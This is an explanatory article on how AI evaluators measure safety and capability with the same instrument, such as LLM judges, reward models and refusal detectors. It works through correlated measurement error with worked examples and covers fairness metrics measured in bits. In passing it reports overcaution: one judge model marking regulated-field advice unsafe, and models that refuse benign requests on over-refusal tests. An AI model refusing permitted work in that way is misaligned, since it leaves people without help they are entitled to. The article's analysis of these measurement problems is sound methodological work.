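# Measuring safety and capability with the same instrument

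## What does it mean to measure safety and capability with the same instrument?

Developers test AI systems for capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks, and for safety, meaning how far it avoids causing or assisting harm. They often measure both with the same tool. One common tool is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) used as a grader, which researchers call an LLM judge. It takes in a user's request and another model's response, then gives the response one grade for helpfulness (how well it serves what the user asked for) and one for harmlessness.

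*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) used such judges to compare two ways of training OpenAI's models for safety. A prompted model graded each response 0 or 1 for safety and 1 to 4 for helpfulness. A flat refusal of a dangerous request scored 1 for safety and 1, the lowest grade, for helpfulness. A refusal with some safety advice got 2 for helpfulness, useful alternatives got 3, and a full answer got 4. To keep the two grades from influencing each other, the researchers told the grader to set aside its view of a response's safety when grading helpfulness, and they averaged helpfulness only over responses that had passed on safety. But this averaging rule lets a single misjudgement change both results. If the grader mistakes a detailed but harmless answer for a dangerous one, the safety score falls and the answer's 4 for helpfulness drops out of the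 average.

Social scientists developed measurement theory to quantify things nobody can observe directly. In its terms, helpfulness and harmlessness are constructs, the properties we want to measure, as distinct from the scores that represent them. An instrument is whatever turns behaviour into a score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count classifiers, annotation guidelines, scoring rules and procedures for adding up results among the instruments of AI evaluation. Here, "instrument" covers a formula, a set of labels, a reward model, a judge together with its prompt, or a test format.

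When a model grades the responses in a safety test, the measuring instrument includes the grading prompt as well as the grading model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separates five safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts with a scoring method) into their prompts and their scorers. A scorer here is the judge model together with its instructions, rubric and scale. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded every answer. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe. The scorer from JailbreakBench, which looks for specific harmful detail, marked about 12% of the same responses unsafe. Both scorers may be working as intended, since they use different definitions of "unsafe". Across all combinations, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe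 rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). This held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

Every score measures its construct with some error, and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, distinguish two kinds. Random error varies from one application to the next, as when a judge gives the same response a 3 and then a 4. It makes a score unreliable, but averaging over many trials reduces it. Systematic error goes in the same direction each time, as when a judge consistently scores long answers too high, so averaging doesn't remove it. Either kind becomes shared error when it affects two scores because they come from the same instrument. Statisticians also call this correlated measurement error.

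### How a reward model and a judge arrive at a score

A reward model is trained on preference data to give any response a numerical score. Developers use it mostly to train chatbots to produce responses that score well, and sometimes for evaluation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard recipe. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. They then train the whole model to give preferred responses higher scores, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response that leads another by d points has a 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) chance of being preferred. A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every response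 would change nothing, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Annotators may choose one answer because it is more useful and another because it is less dangerous, but both choices train the same score, which doesn't record the reasons for them.

An LLM judge needs no special training. The evaluator writes instructions in ordinary language, and the model writes its verdict as text. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a judge that receives one or more responses, the criteria, instructions to grade a single response or compare several, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a grade, a ranking or a label, often with an explanation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used one prompt to ask the judge six Yes-or-No questions, including whether the response was safe, whether it was helpful and whether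 it carried warnings. The judge had to add a line of explanation to each answer. An LLM writes text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written, so under a prompt like this a verdict on safety can influence the verdict on helpfulness that follows it. The choice of judge also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other five models tested by marking most responses in one set unsafe, on the ground that an LLM should not give advice in regulated fields such as finance.

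### What two scores can share

A safety score and a capability score may have only a formula in common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of binary outcomes. The percentage of correct answers on a maths test is calculated the same way. This method counts every failure equally, which is a modest problem for a maths test but a much larger one for a safety benchmark where one failure is a crude joke and another is a usable recipe for a weapon. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use. Some fairness researchers use the same unit as well as the same form of calculation, expressing both accuracy and unfairness in bits of information.

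The two scores can also share labels. To compute accuracy, an evaluator needs a reference verdict for each case, called a gold label. Evaluators often use the same labels to compute fairness, so any prejudice in them affects both scores. For chatbots, the labels are usually human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these are weaker evidence than the answer key to a maths problem, because people give them under instructions and time pressure, reasonable annotators disagree, and a labeller may favour a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model trained on such labels will favour confident answers wherever developers use it, including on questions of safety.

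The scorer can also be biased. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how much surface features of a response, such as an apology, sway LLM judges on safety. Chatbots commonly apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, but the apology doesn't make the response safer. By Khan and Hadfield-Menell's account of the result, an apologetic opening alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. The same bias may well affect a judge's helpfulness scores, since unhelpful refusals also tend to include apologies.

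The effect of test format is easy to overlook. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks rank the models similarly. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests in which models write free answers for a judge to score. When the researchers classified format only as judge-scored or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings. Free-answer tests marked by exact match did not separate cleanly from multiple-choice tests, which suggests that judge-scored tests differ from the rest more because of the judge than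 because of their open-ended questions. If so, part of the apparent effect of format is an effect of the scorer.

| What the two scores share | Example | Error that could enter both |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and unit | Accuracy and unfairness, both in bits | Estimates from a small sample tend to come out too high |
| Labels | One set of human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness | Labellers favour confident answers, right or wrong |
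| Scorer | One LLM judge for helpfulness and harmlessness | An apology moves the grades whatever the content |
| Test format | Multiple-choice tests of reasoning and of refusal | A model that fumbles the answer format loses marks |

### Why evaluators share instruments, and the risk they take

Cost is much of the reason to measure safety and capability with the same instrument. Chehbouni and colleagues examined commonly cited work on LLM judges and found that researchers repeatedly justify using them because they are cheaper than human annotators and easier to apply at scale. Once a judge is running, adding a second criterion takes only another line in the prompt or another short call to the same model. Researchers have a similar incentive to reuse a judge across benchmarks, and three of the five benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

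Checking an instrument against people is expensive as well, and evaluators would rather do it once. Yuan and colleagues had three to five outside reviewers judge each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts on both safety and helpfulness. The reviewers agreed with the automatic graders on both. They rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, against 85% for o3, an older model, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of pairs, against 32% for o3. This is decent evidence about which model is better. It is weaker evidence about errors common to both models' grades, because a mistake that inflated both equally would not change the order. Wallach and colleagues warn that an instrument shown to be valid in one context may not be valid in another, so evaluators have to check it again for each new use. On that view, a judge that matches human opinion on helpfulness still has to be checked on harmlessness.

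A common scale also lets developers combine the results. In OpenAI's training method, one component scores safety and another scores helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product. A fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, while an answer with a safety of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.9 gets only 0.45. However, the shared range doesn't establish that a safety score of 0.5 is worth as much as a helpfulness score of 0.5.

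A shared error can make safety and capability look more aligned than they are if it pushes both scores in the same direction, or more opposed if it pushes them in different directions. Suppose a judge gives polished prose higher grades for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Over many responses the two grades then rise and fall together, and a developer may conclude that better answers are safer when polish accounts for part of the pattern. If the judge instead treats an apology as a sign of both safety and an unhelpful refusal, every apology raises the harmlessness grade and lowers the helpfulness grade, and the developer sees a trade-off that is partly due to the judge's error.

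Some opposition between scores is real rather than an artefact of measurement. Desai and colleagues found that models that score high on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on tests of over-refusal, which contain requests a model ought to answer. If both tests are sound, a model that refuses nearly everything should do well on the first and badly on the second.

To tell a real conflict from a false one, an evaluator needs a clear idea of what harmlessness is, and the field often lacks one. The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review in which 29 experts examined 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4%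 of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, and 17.1% used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring. These figures cover the whole field, with no separate rate for safety, but Bean and colleagues write that alignment benchmarks (8.1% of the sample, or about 36) often target contested notions, and they name "harmlessness" as their example. The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

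A vague construct is especially harmful when the same instrument measures both safety and capability. If the prompt doesn't define harmlessness, an LLM judge has to supply its own meaning, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges frequently substitute their own reading of a criterion even when the prompt defines it. That reading may be little more than a general notion of a good response. The judge can then use the same notion to grade helpfulness, and the two grades will agree for a reason unrelated to whether the response was safe.

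## What do correlated errors do to a pair of scores?

Two short equations are enough to work out what a shared error does to a pair of scores, as with the judge that favours polished prose:

S = s + a·m + e

C = c + b·m + u

Here S is a response's safety score and s its true safety, and C is its capability score and c its true capability. The shared error, m, is in this case how far the response's polish departs from the average. The numbers a and b give the strength and direction of its effect on each score. The remaining errors, e and u, are random and affect one score each. The equations also apply to whole models, with m as how polished a model's writing tends to be.

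Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, use almost the same equations for measurements of molecules in biological samples. Their examples show that a shared error can push two measurements in the same direction or in opposite directions. If a technician adds slightly too much of a reference substance to a sample, every measured concentration in that sample is wrong in the same direction, so a and b have the same sign. If two substances produce overlapping peaks, software has to divide a fixed area between them. Any excess it assigns to one is missing from the other, so a and b have opposite signs.

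### From the equations to a wrong correlation

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Multiplying out the two equations gives

Cov(S,C) = Cov(s,c) + b·Cov(s,m) + a·Cov(c,m) + ab·Var(m)

with no terms in e and u, because those errors are unrelated to everything else. If the shared error is also unrelated to true safety and true capability, the two middle terms are zero and the result is

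Cov(S,C) = Cov(s,c) + ab·Var(m).

Var(m) is the variance of the shared error, or how much that error varies between responses. If a judge is equally generous to every response, Var(m) is zero, and the shared error makes both averages too high but doesn't change the covariance. Generosity that varies between responses distorts the covariance.

The assumption that m is unrelated to s and c is strong. If the models that write the most polished prose are also the most capable, Cov(c,m) is positive, which adds a further error to the observed covariance. We keep this assumption for now.

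Suppose true safety and true capability each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.3, so safer responses tend to be somewhat less capable. Let a = b = 1, Var(m) = 0.5 and Var(e) = Var(u) = 0.25. The observed covariance is then −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and each score has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives an observed correlation of 0.2/1.75, or about +0.11, whereas the true correlation is −0.3.

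If each score instead has its own instrument, with the same error variance of 0.75 but no shared error, the covariance stays at −0.3 and the correlation is −0.3/1.75, or −0.17. This has the right sign but is weaker than the true correlation. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation, and Saccenti and colleagues trace its discovery to Charles Spearman in 1904.

Collecting more responses doesn't help in either case, since a larger sample only estimates the wrong correlation more precisely. Running the judge many times on each response and averaging the grades makes the shared case slightly worse, because it removes e and u but not m. The observed correlation is then 0.2/1.5, or +0.13, a little further from the truth than before.

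The equations also assume that a score rises one point for each point of true safety or capability. Real judges may respond less than that. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims and gave them to seven LLM judges. With thresholds set so that the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the edits that only reworded a claim, the judges changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that altered how far a claim went beyond its evidence. The study tested scientific overclaiming, so the figure may not carry over to harmlessness. But if the scores in the example moved only half a point for each true point, the real conflict would contribute −0.075 to the covariance instead of −0.3. The shared error would then have more influence on the observed correlation, which would be about +0.43.

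Chen and colleagues also give reason to think that a check against human labels could miss such an error. They built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two responses, and these matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, where guessing would match about half. One of the five was MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions with human votes. An evaluator who checks a judge against labels like these may credit the judge for following surface form.

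### What happens when evaluators subtract or add the scores

Sharing an instrument has a real benefit, which appears when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

S − C = (s − c) + (a − b)·m + e − u.

If a = b, the shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the worked example, the remaining error has a variance of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for separate instruments. The true difference between safety and capability has a variance of 2.6, so it accounts for 84% of the variance in the observed difference with one instrument and 63% with two. An evaluator looking for responses that are much safer than they are useful, such as needless refusals, would do better with a single judge of this kind.

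Adding the scores has the opposite effect. The shared error enters S + C twice, so the error variance is 2.5 instead of 1.5. Polish contributes 2.0 to the variance of the total, more than the 1.4 from true safety and capability. A developer who kept only the responses with the highest totals would select more for polish than for merit. Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI did in the training method described earlier, has a similar weakness. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the shared error adds ab·Var(m) to the average product.

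| | One instrument, errors in the same direction (a = b = 1) | One instrument, errors in opposite directions (a = 1, b = −1) | Two separate instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation (true value −0.30) | +0.11 | −0.46 | −0.17 |
| Error variance in S − C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Error variance in S + C | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The errors cancel completely only if a = b, and putting both grades on a 1-to-5 scale doesn't guarantee that. A judge may add a full point for polish when grading helpfulness but only half a point when grading harmlessness. The errors still partly cancel in that case, because (a − b)² is smaller than a² + b² whenever a and b have the same sign. When the signs differ, as with the judge swayed by apologies, subtracting the scores makes the error larger, because the two errors add up in the difference.

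### A false trade-off from one refusal detector

The errors in two scores can have opposite signs even when the judge has no unusual bias. Safety tests often count refusing a harmful request as a success, while over-refusal tests count refusing a benign request as a failure. If both tests use the same detector to identify refusals, and it mistakes other answers for refusals, those mistakes raise the score on the first test and lower the score on the second.

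Two hypothetical models each refuse 80% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, so both should score 80% for safety and 90% for benign compliance. The first model answers plainly, and the detector classifies all its responses correctly. The second adds a caveat to every answer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, and the detector mistakes 20% of those answers for refusals.

The second model answers 20% of the harmful requests. The detector misclassifies a fifth of those answers as refusals, which raises the model's safety score from 80% to 84%. The model also answers 90% of the benign requests, and misclassifying a fifth of those answers lowers its benign compliance to 72%. An evaluator comparing the two models would conclude that the second gave up 18 points of usefulness to gain 4 points of safety, when both differences come from the detector's errors.

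The error is so lopsided because a detector can mistake an answer for a refusal only where there is an answer. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. If a detector wrongly flags a share α of the negative cases and misses a share β of the positive ones, and the true rate of positives is p, then the measured rate is

(1 − β)·p + α·(1 − p).

The measured rate is therefore off by α(1 − p) − βp. If α = 0.2 and β = 0 in both tests, the error is 4 points in the test where p is 80% and 18 points in the test where p is 10%.

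The illusion becomes more convincing with more models. A dozen models could all refuse at these same true rates but differ in how often the detector misclassifies their caveats as refusals. Their scores would then fall exactly on a straight line on a chart of safety against benign compliance, with 4.5 points of compliance lost for every point of safety gained. This would look like a real tradeoff, and nobody could tell from the scores alone that the models all refused at the same rates.

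### When the error depends on the system under test

When one judge grades two systems, its errors cancel out of the comparison only if its average error is the same for both. Otherwise, as Crayton shows, the comparison is wrong by exactly the difference between the two average errors. Evaluators sometimes defend an imperfect judge on the ground that it graded every system, which assumes that the average errors are equal.

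Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with different prompts, some neutral and some pressing for an answer. An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. The scorer's marks on 300 matched cases showed a 9.3-point rise in unsupported claims when the follow-up expressed certainty rather than being neutral. A second LLM's marks, used as the reference, showed a rise of 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both scorers. The evidence is limited because the reference was itself a model and the spread in false-positive rates was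 not statistically significant. Still, relative to that reference, the scorer overstated the rise by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8) despite its high overall F1.

Judges can also be much better at grading one model than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions the values were 0.52 and 0.40, and the difference could have been due to chance. In biology, adjusting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them led to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

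*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) points to two reasons for such differences. A judge that gets a question wrong can't give another model credit for getting it right, so judges understate the accuracy of models better than themselves. Judges also seem to favour models from their own family. Either tendency would cause the shared error to affect comparisons between models, which breaks the assumption that m is unrelated to true capability.

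The clearest case is a finding that Rodrigues had to withdraw. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip: a planner, a booking agent and an advisor. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent received everything its teammates wrote. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given six true facts and one agent's output, and had to flag every fact that the output contradicted. The average share of facts flagged was 28.9% without messages and 55.4% with them. Rodrigues took this increase as a sign that one agent's false belief was contaminating the others.

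But the judge had been told to flag any incompatible statement, whoever had made it. If a planner noted that the booking record gave one city while the task gave another, the note counted as a hallucination. Agents that could read the booking agent's messages wrote more of these notes. Rodrigues then had three judges from different companies re-score the saved outputs and separate the wrong values an agent asserted from those it only reported. Asserted errors fell from 12.5% to 10.4%, which could be chance, while reported errors rose from 14.8% to 36.9%. Of the 50 outputs that the planner and the advisor wrote with messages on, the judges found none that asserted the wrong destination and 49 that attributed it to someone else.

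If the original judge had miscounted such notes equally often in both conditions, both rates would have been too high, but the difference between them would have been about right. But its error grew with the thing being tested, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise to it. A more capable judge would not have helped, because the error came from the question, which is part of the instrument. When Rodrigues scored the three new judges' labels by the original rule, counting every mention of a wrong value, they also showed a rise of 20 points. A developer who used this score to choose between communication methods would have favoured agents that keep quiet about disagreements.

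The re-scoring also has weaknesses. No human has yet checked the new labels, only ten trials had messages on, and the prompts asked agents to report conflicts. In later trials with Claude models as judges, asserted errors fell by 5.1 points with messages on if two judges had to agree, but rose by 1.6 points if either judge's verdict was enough. It is therefore unclear whether messages slightly raise or lower the true hallucination rate. The explanation for the original jump has stronger support, because mentions of wrong values rose under every counting rule in those later trials.

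### Common method variance and the dispute over its size

Psychologists have argued about shared error for more than sixty years. According to Spector's *Method Variance*, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske suggested in 1959 that measuring different things by the same method makes them look more closely related than they are. They proposed a table of correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, to separate the effects of the method from those of the properties being measured. Later researchers called the variation that comes from a shared method "common method variance". A typical worry is that when employees rate both how supportive their boss is and how helpful they are to colleagues in the same survey, a good mood that day could raise both ratings.

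Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, gathered seven analyses of earlier studies and found that method accounted for 18% to 32% of the variance in scores, with an average of 24%. The shared error in the worked example above makes up 0.5 of 1.75, or 29%, which falls within that range. With the other numbers unchanged, 19% would be enough to hide the conflict completely. The 24% should not be read as an estimate for AI evaluation, because it comes from survey respondents rather than LLM judges.

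Podsakoff and colleagues also compared correlations based on one person's ratings with correlations based on ratings from different people, using 233 relationships from 59 meta-analyses. The single-rater correlations were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large, depending on whether the properties were desirable or undesirable. Some of that gap may come from ignorance rather than bias, since a colleague often knows less about a person's attitudes than the person does, which weakens the correlation between raters. Question order had a small effect in a more controlled comparison. Answers to two survey questions about unrelated things correlated at 0.09 when the questions were next to each other and at 0.04 when they were six questions apart. This effect is relevant to judge prompts that ask for several grades in a row.

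Sharing a method can raise the correlation between two scores, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the worked example, the total errors in the two scores correlate at 0.5/0.75, or 0.67. If true safety and true capability also correlated at 0.67, the observed correlation would be exactly right. If true safety and true capability correlated at 0.9, the observed correlation would be too low, at 0.80. Podsakoff and colleagues describe the same pattern in survey research.

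In *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?*, Spector (2006) doubted that a method by itself inflates correlations significantly. He proposed dropping the term "method variance" and looking instead for the biases that arise when a particular method is used to measure a particular construct. This fits the AI cases rather well. The refusal detector made errors on answers with caveats, and the contradiction judge made errors on reported disagreements. A general figure for "LLM judge variance" would not have revealed either problem.

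Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, distinguish common method variance from common method bias, which exists only when the variance is large enough to lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They reviewed 1,710 studies in human resource management and found that statistical tests rarely detected such bias. They also rely on a simulation in which, for survey scales of typical reliability, common method variance produced false positives only when it exceeded 60% of the total variance. They explain this mainly by the ordinary unreliability of scales, which lowers correlations and so offsets the inflation from common method variance. Podsakoff and colleagues reply that the popular tests rest on questionable techniques, so a test that finds no bias is weak evidence that none exists.

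The offset is also smaller in the simple model used here than the 60% figure suggests. If the true correlation in the worked example were +0.3, the observed one would be +0.46, so unreliability would cancel only part of the inflation. Random error pulls any correlation towards zero, so it counteracts a positive shared error when the true correlation is positive but adds to its effect when the true correlation is negative. In the original example, the independent errors alone would weaken the correlation from −0.30 to −0.24, and the shared error then raises it to +0.11.

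## What happens when fairness and accuracy are both measured in bits?

When a model sorts people into categories, such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan, fairness researchers can compute its accuracy and its unfairness from the same table of counts, with the same formula and in the same unit. The formula comes from information theory and measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, U is the model's prediction, Y is the true outcome, and Z is the person's group, such as gender or race.

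### From entropy to four scores

Entropy measures uncertainty. If each outcome y has probability p(y), then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 15% chance has 0.610 bits, and a certainty has none. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|U), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after you learn U. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that learning U brings:

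I(U;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|U).

It is the same in both directions, so U tells you as much about Y as Y does about U. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Conditional mutual information applies the same idea among people who share a third characteristic:

I(U;Z|Y) = H(U|Y) − H(U|Y,Z).

Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, express accuracy and three standard fairness criteria in these terms:

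- Accuracy is I(U;Y), the information that the prediction carries about the true outcome.
- Independence requires I(U;Z) = 0, so each group gets each prediction equally often.
- Separation requires I(U;Z|Y) = 0, so people with the same true outcome get each prediction equally often, whatever their group.
- Sufficiency requires I(Y;Z|U) = 0, so a given prediction comes true equally often in every group.

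For the three fairness criteria, any amount above zero is a violation.

Suppose a model makes predictions for 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and half of each group has a positive outcome. The model is always right about group A and right 70% of the time about group B.

| Group and true outcome | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 50 | 0 |
| A, negative | 0 | 50 |
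| B, positive | 35 | 15 |
| B, negative | 15 | 35 |

Before seeing a prediction, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about a person's outcome. The prediction has a 15% chance of being wrong, so after seeing it you still have 0.610 bits of uncertainty. Accuracy is the difference, 0.390 bits. Each group gets 50 positive predictions, so the independence violation is zero.

For separation, if you know a person's true outcome but not their group, your uncertainty about the model's prediction is again 0.610 bits. Learning their group lowers it to zero for group A and raises it to 0.881 bits for group B, an average of 0.441 bits. The separation violation is the difference between 0.610 and 0.441, which is 0.169 bits.

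A score in bits differs from a percentage of correct answers. When two outcomes are equally common, a model that is right half the time scores zero, but one that is always wrong scores a full bit, because reversing its answers would make every prediction correct.

### The prejudice remover

The prejudice remover of Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, described in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012), was an early use of this approach. They trained simple models on 16,281 census records to predict whether a person had a high income, with gender as the group. Deleting gender lowered a normalised version of I(U;Z), which they called the prejudice index, only from 0.052 to 0.049, because other features carry information about gender.

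The remedy was to add I(U;Z), multiplied by a weight η, to the training loss. This penalty grows as the model's rate of high-income predictions for each gender moves away from its overall rate. At η = 15, the normalised index was 0.024, and the share of correct predictions had dropped from 85.1% to 80.1%.

Because prejudice and accuracy had the same unit, Kamishima and colleagues could divide one by the other to get the prejudice in a model's predictions per unit of information about the true outcome. This ratio fell from 0.210 without the penalty to 0.162 at η = 15, then jumped to 0.394 at η = 30, where prejudice was lowest but the predictions had lost most of their information about income. A rival method was far more efficient by this measure, with a ratio of 0.00002 and 81.3% of its predictions correct. The fairness toolkit AIF360 still offers the prejudice remover, though only for logistic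 regression, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025).

Information measures extend easily beyond two groups and two outcomes. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) used one formula to measure separation across 20 occupations and 9 racial groups, without comparing the groups in pairs. Mutual information also detects any kind of statistical dependence, whereas a correlation coefficient captures only linear dependence.

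However, the common unit did not make the two quantities easy to balance in training. When Xu added the violation to the prediction loss with a fixed multiplier, the models covered only a narrow range of poor compromises. Training worked much better after Xu rescaled each term by its current influence on the model.

### How the four scores constrain each other

Hertweck and Räz split the separation and sufficiency violations into parts:

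I(U;Z|Y) = −I(U;Y) + I(U;Y|Z) + I(U;Z)

I(Y;Z|U) = −I(U;Y) + I(U;Y|Z) + I(Y;Z).

The separation and sufficiency formulas both subtract accuracy and add balance, I(U;Y|Z), which is the information that predictions carry about outcomes within each group. The separation formula also adds the independence violation, while the sufficiency formula adds a "legacy" term, I(Y;Z), which no change to the model can alter because it depends on how outcomes differ between groups in the data.

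Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

separation violation − sufficiency violation = I(U;Z) − I(Y;Z).

A model can satisfy all three criteria only if I(Y;Z) is zero, meaning that each outcome is equally common in every group. Outcome rates usually differ between groups, and a perfect predictor then satisfies separation and sufficiency but violates independence by exactly I(Y;Z).

A well-known dispute involved two of these criteria. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, of racial bias, arguing that it violated a form of separation. The developer replied that it satisfied a form of sufficiency. Both claims were correct, and later proofs showed that an imperfect predictor generally can't satisfy both criteria when rearrest rates differ between groups.

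Hertweck and Räz tested whether a model could at least improve on several criteria at once. They trained logistic regression models on three datasets, using each measure in turn as a penalty. Penalising the independence violation also reduced the separation violation, and vice versa, as the first formula suggests. Separation and sufficiency did not improve together, except in one case on a dataset of German credit records. Penalising balance directly reduced it, but also lowered accuracy so much that neither violation reliably fell.

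A shorter identity connects accuracy with separation alone:

I(U;Y) + I(U;Z|Y) = I(U;(Y,Z)).

The information a prediction gives about a person's outcome and group together is the sum of what it reveals about the outcome and what it reveals about the group beyond that. Xu calls this an information budget. The two-group example shows that the total can change, so a cut in the violation need not produce a gain in accuracy.

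| Correct in group A | Correct in group B | Accuracy (bits) | Separation violation (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.390 | 0.169 | 0.559 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A developer can remove the separation violation by making predictions for group A worse, which leaves 0.119 bits of accuracy, or by making predictions for group B perfect, which gives 1 bit. The separation score is zero either way. Under the identity, accuracy and separation violation can't add up to more than 1 bit, because that is the most a yes-or-no prediction can carry. A model with 0.9 bits of accuracy therefore has at most 0.1 bits of separation violation.

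### When separation has a price

The available data may not allow perfect predictions for group B. Xu therefore studied the frontier, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach at each permitted level of separation violation.

The frontier is concave if developers may choose between predictors at random. If a developer tosses a fair coin for each person to choose between the first two models in the table, and records the toss, accuracy is the average of the two models' accuracies, 0.254 bits, and the violation is the average of their violations, 0.085 bits. A biased coin reaches any other point on the straight line between them. The same is true of any two predictors, so the frontier never falls below a line joining two of its points. Each further cut in the violation therefore reduces accuracy by at least as much as an equal cut before it. Xu also proves that mixing two predictors is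 always enough to get arbitrarily close to the frontier.

Concavity does not guarantee a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and some problems have none. Xu shows that a trade-off is unavoidable under two assumptions: among people with the same true outcome, the features X that the model uses have the same distribution in every group, and every outcome can occur in every group. A predictor with no separation violation can then do no better than the best predictor that ignores group membership. Any further improvement from knowing the group therefore brings some violation.

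Under the first assumption, group membership can improve predictions only through base rates. If high incomes are more common among men in the data, a model that knows a person's gender can adjust its guess. Two people with the same true income and the same features may then get different predictions. The accuracy a model must lose to satisfy separation is the accuracy this adjustment adds.

If the model does worse on group B because B's features are less informative, the theorem's first assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply to the two-group example. Even a model that isn't given group membership can then violate separation. If the features were equally informative in both groups, perfect predictions for A would mean that perfect predictions for B were possible too, and a developer could fix the model's errors on B without making its predictions for A worse.

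Xu tested the theory on several datasets. On the Adult census dataset, a neural network trained without gender had almost no separation violation. A network that also received gender was more accurate in bits but clearly violated separation, as the theorem predicts. This doesn't prove the theory, because a trained network only approximates the best possible predictor.

Enforcing fairness reduced accuracy slightly on Adult and substantially on Bank, a set of 45,211 records used to predict which clients would take out a savings product, grouped by marital status. On Bank, accuracy stayed near its maximum until the fairness violation was almost zero, then dropped steeply. The difference also appears in more familiar measures. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the equalised-odds gap is the average difference between groups in false-positive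 and false-negative rates. On Adult, tightening the limit on the gap from 5 percentage points to 1 lowered the AUROC of Xu's method from 0.798 to 0.793. On Bank, tightening it from 2 points to 1 lowered the AUROC from 0.914 to 0.880.

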